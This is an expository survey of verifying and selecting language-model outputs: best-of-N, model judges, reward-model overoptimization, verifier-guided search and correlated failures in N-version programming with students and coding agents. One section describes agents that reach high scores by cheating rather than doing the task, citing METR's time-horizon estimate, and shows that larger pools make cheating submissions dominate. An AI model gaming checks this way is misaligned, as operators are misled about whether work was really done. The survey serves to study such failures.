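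A selector that is only slightly better than chance can still be useful. Sunkaraneni and colleagues consider a model that compares two candidates and prefers the correct one with probability 1/2 + σ. If its judgments are independent, the probability that a majority of r comparisons picks the wrong candidate is at most e^(−2rσ²). For σ = 0.09, this bound falls below 1% after about 285 comparisons. Independence is hard to achieve, however, because a model misled once by a wrong answer may make the same mistake every time.

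They also tested this kind of selection on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks. GPT-5.4 nano solved 67.0% of the tasks in a single run. When it made eight attempts per task, 79.0% of the tasks had at least one patch that passed the benchmark's hidden tests. A selector without access to those tests had models reject bad patches and then compare the rest in pairs. Its choices solved 76.4% of the tasks, which is almost four fifths of the possible gain over a single run. Of the 118 tasks the system still failed, 105 had no passing patch to select, and in the other 13 the selector chose a failing patch when a passing one was available.

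This is good evidence that model judges can sometimes achieve most of the gain that an exact check would. But the results varied with the model and the information available. With eight attempts per task by another model, Qwen3.6-27B, the selector achieved only 24% of the possible gain. When the researchers let it read the rest of the software project, σ rose from 0.04 to 0.09 and the selector achieved 40% of the gain from the same patches. In another setting, the judge's preferences matched correctness so poorly that selection did worse than submitting a single attempt.

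### Proof checkers and the statements they check

If a proof checker's software is sound, the ceiling for proving a formal statement is close to 100%. But Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, point out that Lean cannot process every mathematical proof. The rest have to be judged another way.

The formal statement may also misstate the problem. Suppose a project translates 50 problems into Lean and leaves out a condition in one of them. No proof of that statement solves the original problem, yet drawing more samples makes the system more likely to find one. If the omission makes the statement trivial, it will be among the first that the system "solves". If the model also writes the translations and the operator keeps whichever version has a proof, the selection will favour translations that are too easy.

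### Majority votes and model judges

The limit on a majority vote's accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Iyengar calculated this from 10,000 answers by a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters to each of 128 problems from MATH. A single answer was right 27% of the time, and the vote stayed near 43%, or about 55 problems. Coverage reached 98%, meaning the model produced the correct answer at least once on about 125 problems.

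A model judge can accept an uncommon correct answer, but it can also accept a common mistake. Iyengar studied the verdicts of eight judges, choosing one at random for each call. On MATH-500, single calls accepted 93.1% of the correct answers and 50.7% of the wrong ones. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.8. On a problem that the model solves half the time, this limits the chance that an accepted answer is correct to about 65%.

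On MATH-500, running the check nine times and taking the majority verdict barely changed the outcome. It accepted more of the correct answers (95.5%) but also more of the wrong ones (53.4%), so the ratio of the two rates, t/f, fell slightly. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls accepted 7% more of the correct answers and 25% fewer of the wrong ones than a single call. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidates and by 4.8 points with 64.

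Whether more calls help depends on how the judges' mistakes are distributed, because a majority vote amplifies whatever most calls conclude. On MATH-500, a third of the 11,015 wrong answers convinced at least six of the eight judges, and asking again usually confirmed the mistake. According to Iyengar, additional calls lower the ceiling on a task exactly when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. In one of his artificial examples, 60% of the wrong answers fool a judge 75% of the time, and the rest do so 5% of the time. The judge always accepts 90% of the correct answers and always rejects the other 10%. If 40% of the candidates are correct, unlimited calls lower the ceiling from 56% to 50%.

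*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that finer scores, repeated evaluation and splitting the assessment into separate criteria improve a judge, and that better judges improve best-of-N selection among long agent runs. These claims are compatible with Iyengar's GPQA result, but his MATH-500 result shows that repeated evaluation can't be relied on everywhere.

Putting average error rates into the formula can also give a misleading prediction. On GPQA, the rates at which the judges accepted correct and wrong answers varied with the difficulty of the question. When Iyengar used the average rates, the formula predicted a gain of 10.0 points from nine calls with 64 candidates, about twice the real gain of 4.8. With the rates for individual questions in a test sample, it predicted a gain of 4.6 points for new questions.

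### Combining many weak verifiers

An operator can combine verifiers that make different mistakes. If their errors are independent, each verifier that accepts an answer multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by its own t/f. Five verifiers as weak as the MATH-500 judges would multiply the odds by about 21 if they all accepted the answer. But the operator needs to know how far to trust each verifier, and usually has few human-marked answers to estimate this from.

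Saad-Falcon and colleagues developed a method called Weaver to estimate how often verifiers err. It turns each verifier's scores into accept or reject votes, drops the least useful verifiers, and estimates the error rates of the rest from how often pairs of them agree. If two verifiers err independently, their rate of agreement depends only on their error rates and the share of answers that are correct. The researchers estimated that share from a labeled sample of 1% of the data. With enough pairs of verifiers, Weaver can find error rates that fit all the observed agreements. It then uses those rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be correct.

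The researchers drew 100 answers per question from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters and used 33 judges and reward models as verifiers. The table gives average results on four sets of maths, science and general knowledge questions.

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% |
| Unweighted average of ten reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority vote | 72.2% |
| Single top-ranked reward model | 72.7% |
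| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Coverage (a correct answer exists) | 91.9% |

Weaver achieved 82% of the possible gain, while averaging ten reward models achieved almost none. But three of the four sets are multiple-choice tests, so some of the coverage may come from lucky guesses.

Weaver's result on GPQA is hard to reconcile with Iyengar's. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report 72.1% on GPQA Diamond, a selection of GPQA questions. When Iyengar chose the answer with the highest Weaver score from the data they released, he got 86–93% on MATH-500 but only about 43% on 646 GPQA questions, which was worse than a single call to a judge. The two analyses cover different questions, which may explain part of the difference. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting Weaver separately to groups of questions, sorted by how often the model had answered correctly. An operator who didn't know the correct answers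 couldn't sort questions that way. Until someone explains the gap, Weaver's average is better evidence of what combined verifiers can achieve than of what an operator should expect on new questions.

Weaver also had trouble on a set of very hard competition problems, where few of the candidates were correct. The formula predicts this, because when the solve rate is low, most of the answers that even a good verifier accepts are wrong.

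### More coverage without more correct submissions

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) shows how large the gap between coverage and selection can be. Yue and Qu tested a fine-tuned Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 441 geometry problems, 406 of which an existing solver had failed to solve. A single answer was right 24.2% of the time. To select among multiple answers, they used a vote that weighted each answer by the score a trained verifier gave it.

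| | 8 samples | 16 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 60.3% | 68.9% |
| Success of the selected answer | 37.9% | 38.0% |

Doubling the number of samples made the correct answer available on about 38 more problems, but the selector gained practically nothing.

Most of the failures occurred when the correct answer was rare. The weighted vote chose the correct answer 76% of the time when it appeared three or more times among the 16 samples, 14% when it appeared twice, and 5% when it appeared once. Picking the single answer with the highest verifier score worked better when the correct answer appeared twice (27%) or once (15%), but worse when it was common. Problems newly covered by additional samples tend to have only one or two correct samples, so the added coverage was mainly where the selector was weakest.

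Yue and Qu also asked whether the correct answers came from valid reasoning. For each of 195 covered problems, they took one solution that reached the correct number and had GPT-5.4 check its argument, without telling it which answer was right. GPT-5.4 judged 12 of the arguments valid, rejected 181 and was uncertain about two. Human reviewers agreed with all 20 verdicts they checked. About 12% of all rejections, including those of solutions with wrong answers, involved facts that the written problem didn't fully settle, so GPT-5.4 may have been too strict in some cases.

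Even allowing for that, the result contrasts sharply with the grade-school maths problems, where Brown and colleagues found mostly sound reasoning behind the expected answers. Checking the final number may be adequate for a user who needs only the number, but a user who relied on it to find proofs for these geometry problems would have received mostly invalid arguments.

### Correct answers that the check rejects

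Verifiers also reject correct answers. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that verifiers for maths benchmarks often recognise only some of the valid responses. If a verifier never accepts a wrong answer, these rejections only increase the number of samples needed. A verifier that accepts half of the correct answers (t = 0.5) doubles the average number of attempts needed to get one accepted. Stroebl and colleagues mention one exception, where the verifier rejects every correct solution to a problem, but they don't know whether this happens in practice.

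If the verifier does accept some wrong answers, rejecting correct ones also lowers the ceiling. In the earlier example with p = 0.2 and f = 0.05, halving t from 0.95 to 0.475 lowers the odds that an accepted answer is correct from 19:4 to 9.5:4, and the ceiling from 83% to 70%.

A check can lower the success rate when there is only one candidate. Iyengar analysed runs of a software repair agent on 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with a language model judging the patches. A single attempt was correct 32.5% of the time. Submitting only patches that the judge rated more likely right than wrong lowered this to 25.1%, so the judge must have rejected almost a quarter of the correct patches. Iyengar's method for choosing a threshold therefore used no check with one attempt, a lenient check with two, and a stricter one with four or more.

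An operator who doesn't count abstention as a failure may prefer a strict check. In the example with p = 0.2, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, checking a single candidate lowers the rate of correct submissions from 20% to 19% and the rate of wrong ones from 80% to 4%.

A stricter threshold can reduce wrong submissions much further if it removes a larger share of wrong answers than of correct ones. For example, it might lower t to 0.5 and f to 0.001, with p still at 0.2.

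| Candidates | Correct submission | Wrong submission | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% | 90% |
| 10 | 65% | 0.5% | 35% |
| 50 | 99% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

With ten candidates, this system leaves a third of its attempts at the task to a person, but almost everything it submits is correct. With 50, it rarely leaves any to a person. The strict check rejects half of the correct candidates, but the operator can make up for this by drawing more.

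## Whether picking the highest score from a larger pool makes the choice worse

A verifier that only accepts or rejects candidates limits the success rate, but a larger pool never lowers that rate. A larger pool can lower it when the system submits the candidate with the highest score. The verifier in such a system is often a reward model, and the highest score reflects partly the candidate's quality and partly the reward model's mistakes. A larger pool contains more good candidates but also more scoring mistakes. Whether the choice gets better or worse depends mainly on how large the biggest mistakes are compared with the real differences in quality.

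### Why the top score is partly luck

Suppose that each candidate's score is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected quality of a candidate with a given score is then:

expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. The two variances are equal here, so on average half of any score is quality and half is error.

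If the scores had no errors, the best of ten candidates would average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 would average 2.51. The errors spread the scores out by a factor of √2, so the highest of ten scores averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Half of that is quality, so the winner's expected quality is 1.09 with ten candidates. With 100 candidates, it is 1.77.

A larger pool therefore improves the choice in this example, even though the winning score overstates the winner's quality by an average of 1.77 with 100 candidates, compared with 1.09 with ten.

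### When the largest errors exceed the largest differences in quality

The result changes if the errors have a heavier tail than quality, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than extreme quality. Suppose a reward model scores 999 candidates in 1,000 exactly right and grossly overrates the other. A gross error is at least 10, and the chance that it exceeds x is 10/x, so half of these errors are above 20 and a tenth are above 100. Quality is still normally distributed, so a true quality of 10 almost never occurs. The table shows the winner's average quality in standard deviations.

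| Candidates | Perfect scores | Normal errors | Rare gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | about 0 |

For pools of 10 or 100, the reward model with rare gross errors is better than the one with normal errors. But a pool of 1,000 has a 63% chance of containing at least one grossly overrated candidate, which then gets the highest score. A pool of 10,000 contains about ten of them, and the one with the largest error is selected. Its quality is about average, so submitting the first output would have worked about as well, with 9,999 fewer samples.

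Testing this reward model on small pools would give an operator little warning of gross errors, because 99% of pools of ten contain none. A very high score is a better clue. A candidate that scores 20 is almost certainly overrated, because one in 2,000 candidates has an error that large and almost none is actually that good.

### How far best-of-N moves from the original model

Researchers often measure the strength of selection by how far it moves the outputs from those of the original model. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the factor by which selection has changed each output's probability and averages the logarithm of that factor over the selected outputs. For best-of-N, the divergence is at most:

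log N − (N − 1)/N

To see why, let u be the share of the model's outputs that score lower than a given output. For a random output, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of N outputs, it has density N × u^(N − 1), which is also the factor by which selection changes the output's probability. The divergence is therefore:

∫ N u^(N − 1) × log(N u^(N − 1)) du = log N + (N − 1) × ∫ N u^(N − 1) log u du = log N − (N − 1)/N

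Both integrals run from 0 to 1, and the second equals −1/N. Tied scores can only lower the divergence, so the formula is an upper bound.

The bound is 1.4 for ten candidates, 3.6 for 100 and 10.0 for 60,000. Once the pool is large, doubling it adds only about 0.7 to the bound. The factor N × u^(N − 1) is at most N, so best-of-N can make an output at most N times as probable as before. A rare output that the reward model badly overrates can still become common if N is large enough.

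### Experiments on overoptimization

The best-known measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because collecting enough human judgments would have been expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of people. They used it to compare pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then selected answers with the smaller models and scored those answers with the gold model.

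As the pool grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the divergence, a simple formula describes the change in the gold score:

gain = d × (α − β × d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results from pools of up to 1,000 candidates, then tested it on pools of up to 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after all the results were in.

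The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. The fall is slow because divergence grows with the logarithm of N. If the best pool had 100 candidates, the loss under the formula would be about 8% of the peak gain with 1,000 candidates and about 26% with 10,000. The pool would need about five million candidates before the selected answer was no better than a random one. This decline is much less alarming than the one in the example with rare gross errors, and an operator who somewhat overshoots the best pool size loses little.

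With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. More training comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Using a larger model to write the answers improved them but hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked.

Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed errors alone cannot explain the fall, since the winner's quality would then keep rising as the pool grew. They suspect that strong selection favours answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, a reward model trained on data in which longer answers were better may give high scores to answers that are far too long.

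The gold model only approximates human judgment, and the experiment doesn't account for any errors in the gold model's scores. The experiment also used models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a similar design with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used each one to select from up to 8,192 responses per prompt on 128 new prompts. For each reward model, they recorded the highest average gold score it reached at any pool size.

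This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. It followed a + b × √(log M), where a and b are constants, and √(log M) increases by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse. The exact form is less certain, because for the smallest reward model, log M fitted about as well as √(log M), and slightly better when the comparisons contained random mistakes.

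Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model with normally distributed quality, why data and selection limit each other. If σ is the standard deviation of quality, K the divergence and p the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt, the average gain is at most:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Once K exceeds the logarithm in this formula, stronger selection cannot raise the limit, because the comparisons contain too little information about which responses are best. Using a much larger pool therefore requires a reward model trained on much more data.

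### A proof that best-of-N can get worse

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how close best-of-N can come to an ideal selection when the reward model is imperfect. In their setting, every response has a true reward that the operator cannot see. The reward model estimates it with a root-mean-square error of ε, measured on ordinary responses from the original model. ε can therefore be small even if the reward model is badly wrong about a few rare responses.

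The result also depends on how often the original model writes good responses, which Huang and colleagues measure with a coverage coefficient, C. They divide the probability an ideal model gives each response by the original model's probability, then average this ratio over the ideal model's responses. If the ideal model is the original one without its wrong answers, and the original is right with probability p, then C = 1/p, so a model that is right 1% of the time has a coefficient of 100. This is different from coverage in the sense of the share of tasks with a correct candidate.

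With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, their bound on how far best-of-N falls short of the ideal model is:

shortfall ≤ C/N + ε × √N

The term C/N shrinks as the pool grows because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good response. The term ε × √N grows because best-of-N can make a response up to N times as probable. The mean squared error can therefore be up to N times as large on selected responses as on ordinary ones, and the root-mean-square error up to √N times as large. The two terms are about equal when N is about (C/ε)^(2/3).

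Huang and colleagues also prove that the loss described by the growing term can actually occur. For any sufficiently large N, they construct a problem on which best-of-N falls short by about ε × √N, up to logarithmic factors. This is a worst case, so it does not imply that every task suffers, but it does mean that a small average error cannot guarantee good results from an unlimited pool. An operator may not be able to tell at what N the decline begins, particularly since it can differ for each prompt.

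### A more cautious way to select

Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called InferenceTimePessimism, which gives high scores less influence. The operator draws N responses and calculates a cutoff from their scores. The method then goes through the responses and accepts each one with probability:

(score − cutoff) / (highest possible score − cutoff)

The method never accepts a response below the cutoff, and it submits the first one it accepts. A setting called β determines the cutoff and limits how much more probable any response can become. This limit does not rise with N, so a larger pool cannot keep increasing the influence of rare, overrated responses. With the right β, the shortfall is about ε × √C, which matches the best any method can guarantee, up to a constant factor. Reducing the reward model's error to an eighth reduces this shortfall to an eighth, but it reduces the upper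 bound on the shortfall of a well-tuned best-of-N only to a quarter.

The researchers compared the two methods on GSM8K, the grade-school maths problems, using four reward models. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single response from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best of 8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
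| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Choosing the highest score from 8,192 responses was worse than submitting a single response with the weakest reward model, but much better with the two strongest, where it was about as good as the cautious method. On MATH, a harder set of problems, choosing from 8,192 responses improved accuracy with all four reward models. Accuracy could have been higher at some smaller N, but when the reward model is good, choosing from a very large pool is often still better than submitting a single response.

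The comparison also favours the cautious method, because Huang and colleagues report it with the best β but did not tune N for best-of-N in the table. Tuning both would probably reduce the difference. The researchers expected only a small advantage on these tasks anyway, because in their theory a well-tuned best-of-N is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong.

### When only the order of the responses counts

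*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, a newer paper by Sriraman and Block, reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N. It measures success by win rate, the probability that the selected response is truly better than a random response from the original model, with ties counting as half. It measures the reward model's error by how often that model ranks two ordinary responses incorrectly.

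Under these definitions, Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, meaning that no other way of selecting from the same model's outputs can guarantee a much better win rate. They also prove that InferenceTimePessimism can do far worse by this measure.

The two papers differ in whether they assume that the size of a difference in quality matters or only the order. Huang and colleagues' proof that best-of-N is suboptimal relies on rare responses with a very high reward. Missing these considerably lowers the average reward but hardly affects the win rate, because each win counts the same regardless of its margin. Likewise, if 1% of the selected answers are disastrous, the win rate falls by at most about one percentage point, however much harm they do. Win rate is therefore better suited to comparing two chatbots' writing than to making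 decisions about an agent that could delete a customer's records.

The disagreement largely disappears for tasks with right and wrong answers, because average reward and win rate are equivalent there. Both papers find that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal in that case, but that it can perform poorly when N is too large.

For large pools, Sriraman and Block suggest ranking the candidates by score, keeping the top 1/M, and submitting one of these at random. With M = 100 and 10,000 candidates, the operator would pick randomly from the 100 highest-scoring. Their guarantee for this method does not get worse as the pool grows, because no output can become more than about M times as probable as it is in a single draw.

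The earlier example with rare gross errors shows why this helps. Among 10,000 candidates, about ten are grossly overrated, and picking the highest score always selects one of them. Picking at random from the top 100 selects one only about 10% of the time, and the average quality is about 2.4, slightly better than best-of-100. But if the operator set M to 1,000, the overrated candidates would fill most of the ten places the method picks from. The remedy therefore makes a large N safe, but the operator still has to find a good M. The paper contains no experiments, so how well the method works with real reward models is unknown.

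### When a verifier selects during the search

In verifier-guided search, the verifier scores solutions before they are complete. The model writes several possible next steps, and the system keeps the partial solutions with the highest scores, continues each in several ways, and repeats the process until the solutions are finished. This can save computation on attempts that would fail, but if the verifier rejects a good start, the system never returns to it.

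In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared this search with plain repeated sampling. They used two language models with 7 billion parameters each and two kinds of verifier. One estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether its steps were correct. They measured coverage at each sample size, in the usual sense rather than Huang and colleagues' sense.

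With one finished solution per problem, the search was clearly better than repeated sampling. On GSM8K, searching with the step-checking verifier raised coverage by more than 20 points. But repeated sampling had overtaken it by 16 solutions and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the search that used the other verifier at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The search fell behind even though it generated more text, since it wrote eight possible next steps for every partial solution it kept.

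The gap was usually wider on harder problems. At 32 solutions, the search with the chance-estimating verifier was 3 points behind on the easiest level of MATH and 24 points behind on the hardest. Yu and colleagues traced most of the failures to the verifier. In 77–89% of the failed searches they examined, the model had written a partial solution that could still have led to the right answer, but the system discarded every such solution at some step.

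The system kept a usable partial solution more often, by up to 12 points, when it chose partial solutions at random but favored those with higher scores. Like Sriraman and Block's remedy, this method relies less on the exact ranking.

These results matter most to an operator who can reliably check finished answers. Without such a check, someone still has to choose among the 32 solutions, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how often that choice would be right. In these experiments, an operator who wanted only one finished solution would have done much better with the search.

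### Outputs that get a high score by cheating

A reward model can make accidental errors, but an agent may also find a way to pass the check without doing the task. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider its figures robust.

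Attempts that cheat are especially harmful to best-of-N if they score higher than honest ones. Suppose an agent solves a task honestly in 5% of its attempts, cheats its way to a slightly higher score in another 5%, and fails visibly in the rest. The operator submits the attempt with the highest score, so an honest solution is submitted only if the pool contains at least one and no attempt cheated, which has probability 0.95^N − 0.90^N.

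| Attempts | Apparent success | Honest solution submitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% |
| 10 | 65% | 25% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 0.6% |

Going from one attempt to ten makes an honest submission five times as likely. With 100 attempts, the system appears to succeed almost every time, but nearly everything it submits comes from cheating. If cheating and honest attempts scored the same and the operator chose between them at random, the share of honest submissions would level off at 50% instead of falling close to zero.

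## Whether repeated attempts fail independently

The chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but only if the attempts are independent. Iyengar reports that a small Llama-3 model was right in 27% of its single attempts at MATH problems. By the formula, it should solve 96% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, but it solved only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

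Attempts by one model at one problem are independent, since the software makes fresh random draws each time. But the operator doesn't know how hard the problem is, and each failure is evidence that it is hard. Suppose each attempt has a 54% chance of success on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. The first attempt at a random problem then succeeds 27% of the time. After three failures, the problem is probably one the model can't solve, and the fourth attempt succeeds only about 5% of the time.

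Failures recur for three main reasons. Some tasks are hard for every attempt, which limits the gain from sampling one model again. Different models share weaknesses, which limits the gain from adding a second model. The same wrong answer can also fool several judges, which limits the gain from checking again. In Iyengar's MATH-500 experiment, a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six of the eight judges. If the judges had erred independently at their average rate, about 15% would have.

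### Juries, hardware and software

The Condorcet jury theorem, from 1785, is the classic argument for combining several fallible opinions. If jurors err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority of a large enough jury is almost certainly right. Three such jurors who are each right 90% of the time reach the correct majority verdict 97.2% of the time. If their errors always coincide, because one misleading witness fools all three or none of them, the majority is right only 90% of the time, the same as a single juror.

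Engineers use the same reasoning when they install three copies of a part and take the majority output. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that this works well for hardware because parts wear out independently, but that it does not necessarily work for software. A program fails because of a design mistake, and every copy contains the same mistake.

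In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification so that their failures are less likely to coincide, and the system uses the majority output. If three programs each fail independently on a share q of inputs, at least two fail together on about 3q² of inputs. With programs that each fail on one input in a thousand, the system would then lack a correct majority on only about three inputs in a million.

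### The Knight–Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program had to read radar data, check 15 geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use any reference book but could not discuss the project with each other.

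Each of the 27 programs had to pass 200 random tests before the experiment began. Knight and Leveson then ran them all on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Programs from the two universities also failed together, so a common teacher cannot explain the shared failures.

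Some of the mistakes were subtle. To test whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can check whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. One resulting program failed 231 times because of this and another failed 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Knight and Leveson blame these mistakes on gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, not on the specification.

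Voting still reduced failures. Based on the published counts, an average set of three programs would fail on about 37 inputs per million, compared with 702 for an average single program. If the programs had failed independently, the set would have failed on about one. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it fails. They also warned that other programs might give different results.

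### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected Knight and Leveson's experiment. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990). The critics argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the faults, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also cited a UCLA study of six programs in which the developers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

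Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and a vote then fails just as it would if the faults were identical. They also cited a NASA study of 20 programs, written with a method close to UCLA's, which found that failures were not independent. This is strong evidence against the critics on independence. But an average program in the study failed on 0.6% of inputs and an average set of three on 0.02%, which supports the critics' view that voting can make software much more reliable.

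When failure rates are very low, nobody can determine by testing whether attempts fail independently. Butler and Finelli make this point about software on which lives depend in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail on one input in 100,000 and their failures are independent, both will fail together on one input in ten billion. Checking that would take tens of billions of tests, and far fewer tests could easily miss a common fault that made joint failures a thousand times more frequent.

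### The same specification with coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages into 69 configurations, each of which wrote one program. Of these programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. The table compares them with the students' programs, with failures given per million inputs.

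| | Students | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs with no failures | 6 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 127 | about 115 |
| Average failures of one program | 702 | 387 |
| Average failures of three programs voting | about 37 | 131 |
| The same, if failures were independent | about 1 | less than 1 |

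An average agent-written program failed less often than an average student-written one, but voting reduced failures by a factor of only 3 for the agents' programs, compared with 19 for the students'. The agents' gain came mostly from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures, not far above the 131 for three programs voting together.

The results are almost exactly what we would see if 18 of the programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three programs would then fail on all 419 whenever at least two of the three belonged to this group, which happens for 31% of the possible sets. Most of the other sets never fail. Ron and colleagues trace the most common failures to a single mistake. The programs were supposed to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many calculated the circle that passes through all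 three points, although a smaller circle can contain them if they form a triangle with an obtuse angle.

The agents made this mistake in all three languages and with several agent systems, perhaps because their models had learned from much of the same text. None of the accepted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed at all, so any one of them was better than the average vote among three programs. An operator could not have known that without an independent way to check the outputs. The experiment covers only one specification, with one program from each configuration.

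### Which kinds of variety help

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt, one of which asked for an unconventional solution. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs of the remaining programs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, 72% did.

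They then had groups of programs vote on every test and divided the gain from voting by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The table shows the resulting share for groups of five.

| What the group varies | Same for all five | At least two different |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Kind of prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models did the most to make failures independent, and asking for unconventional solutions made little difference. Even the most independent pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, failed together more often than expected by chance. The researchers read the faulty programs and found that failures on different inputs often had the same cause, so counting only failures on the same input can miss some shared causes.

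A group with more independent failures is not necessarily more reliable. Groups of five from one model were right 94% of the time, compared with 91% for mixed groups, probably because strong models had more programs left after the basic tests. These percentages are hard to interpret because Nogueira and colleagues report that a single program was right 88% of the time, yet only about two thirds of the programs they kept passed every test.

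Their calculation of chance also treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard. If some inputs defeat most programs, programs will fail on them together even without making the same mistake. The result therefore doesn't separate failures caused by shared difficulty from those caused by shared errors, although the distinction matters little to an operator who relies on the vote.

### When a second model adds coverage

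In best-of-N with a good verifier, the attempts don't need to agree, and one correct candidate is enough. A second model is then worth adding if it can solve tasks on which the first keeps failing. Iyengar turns this into an exact condition. Suppose the operator has N samples from model A and considers replacing a share λ of them with samples from model B. If p_A and p_B are the two models' success rates on a task, coverage becomes:

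1 − average of (1 − p_A)^((1 − λ)N) × (1 − p_B)^(λN)

The average runs over all tasks. Differentiating with respect to λ at λ = 0 shows that replacing some samples helps exactly when:

average of w × log(1 − p_B) < average of w × log(1 − p_A), where w = (1 − p_A)^N

The weight w is the probability that all N samples from A fail. It is close to zero on tasks that A solves easily, so B's success on those tasks gets almost no weight.

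Suppose model A solves half of the tasks 50% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. The operator could combine it with a stronger model that has the same weaknesses, solving the first half 60% of the time and the second half 1% of the time, or with a weaker model that solves every task 10% of the time.

| Ten samples per task | A's easy tasks | A's hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
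| All from A | 99.9% | 9.6% | 54.7% |
| Five from A, five from the stronger model | almost 100% | 9.6% | 54.8% |
| Five from A, five from the weak model | 98.2% | 43.8% | 71.0% |

The weak model, which is right far less often, adds 16 points of coverage, while the stronger one adds practically none.

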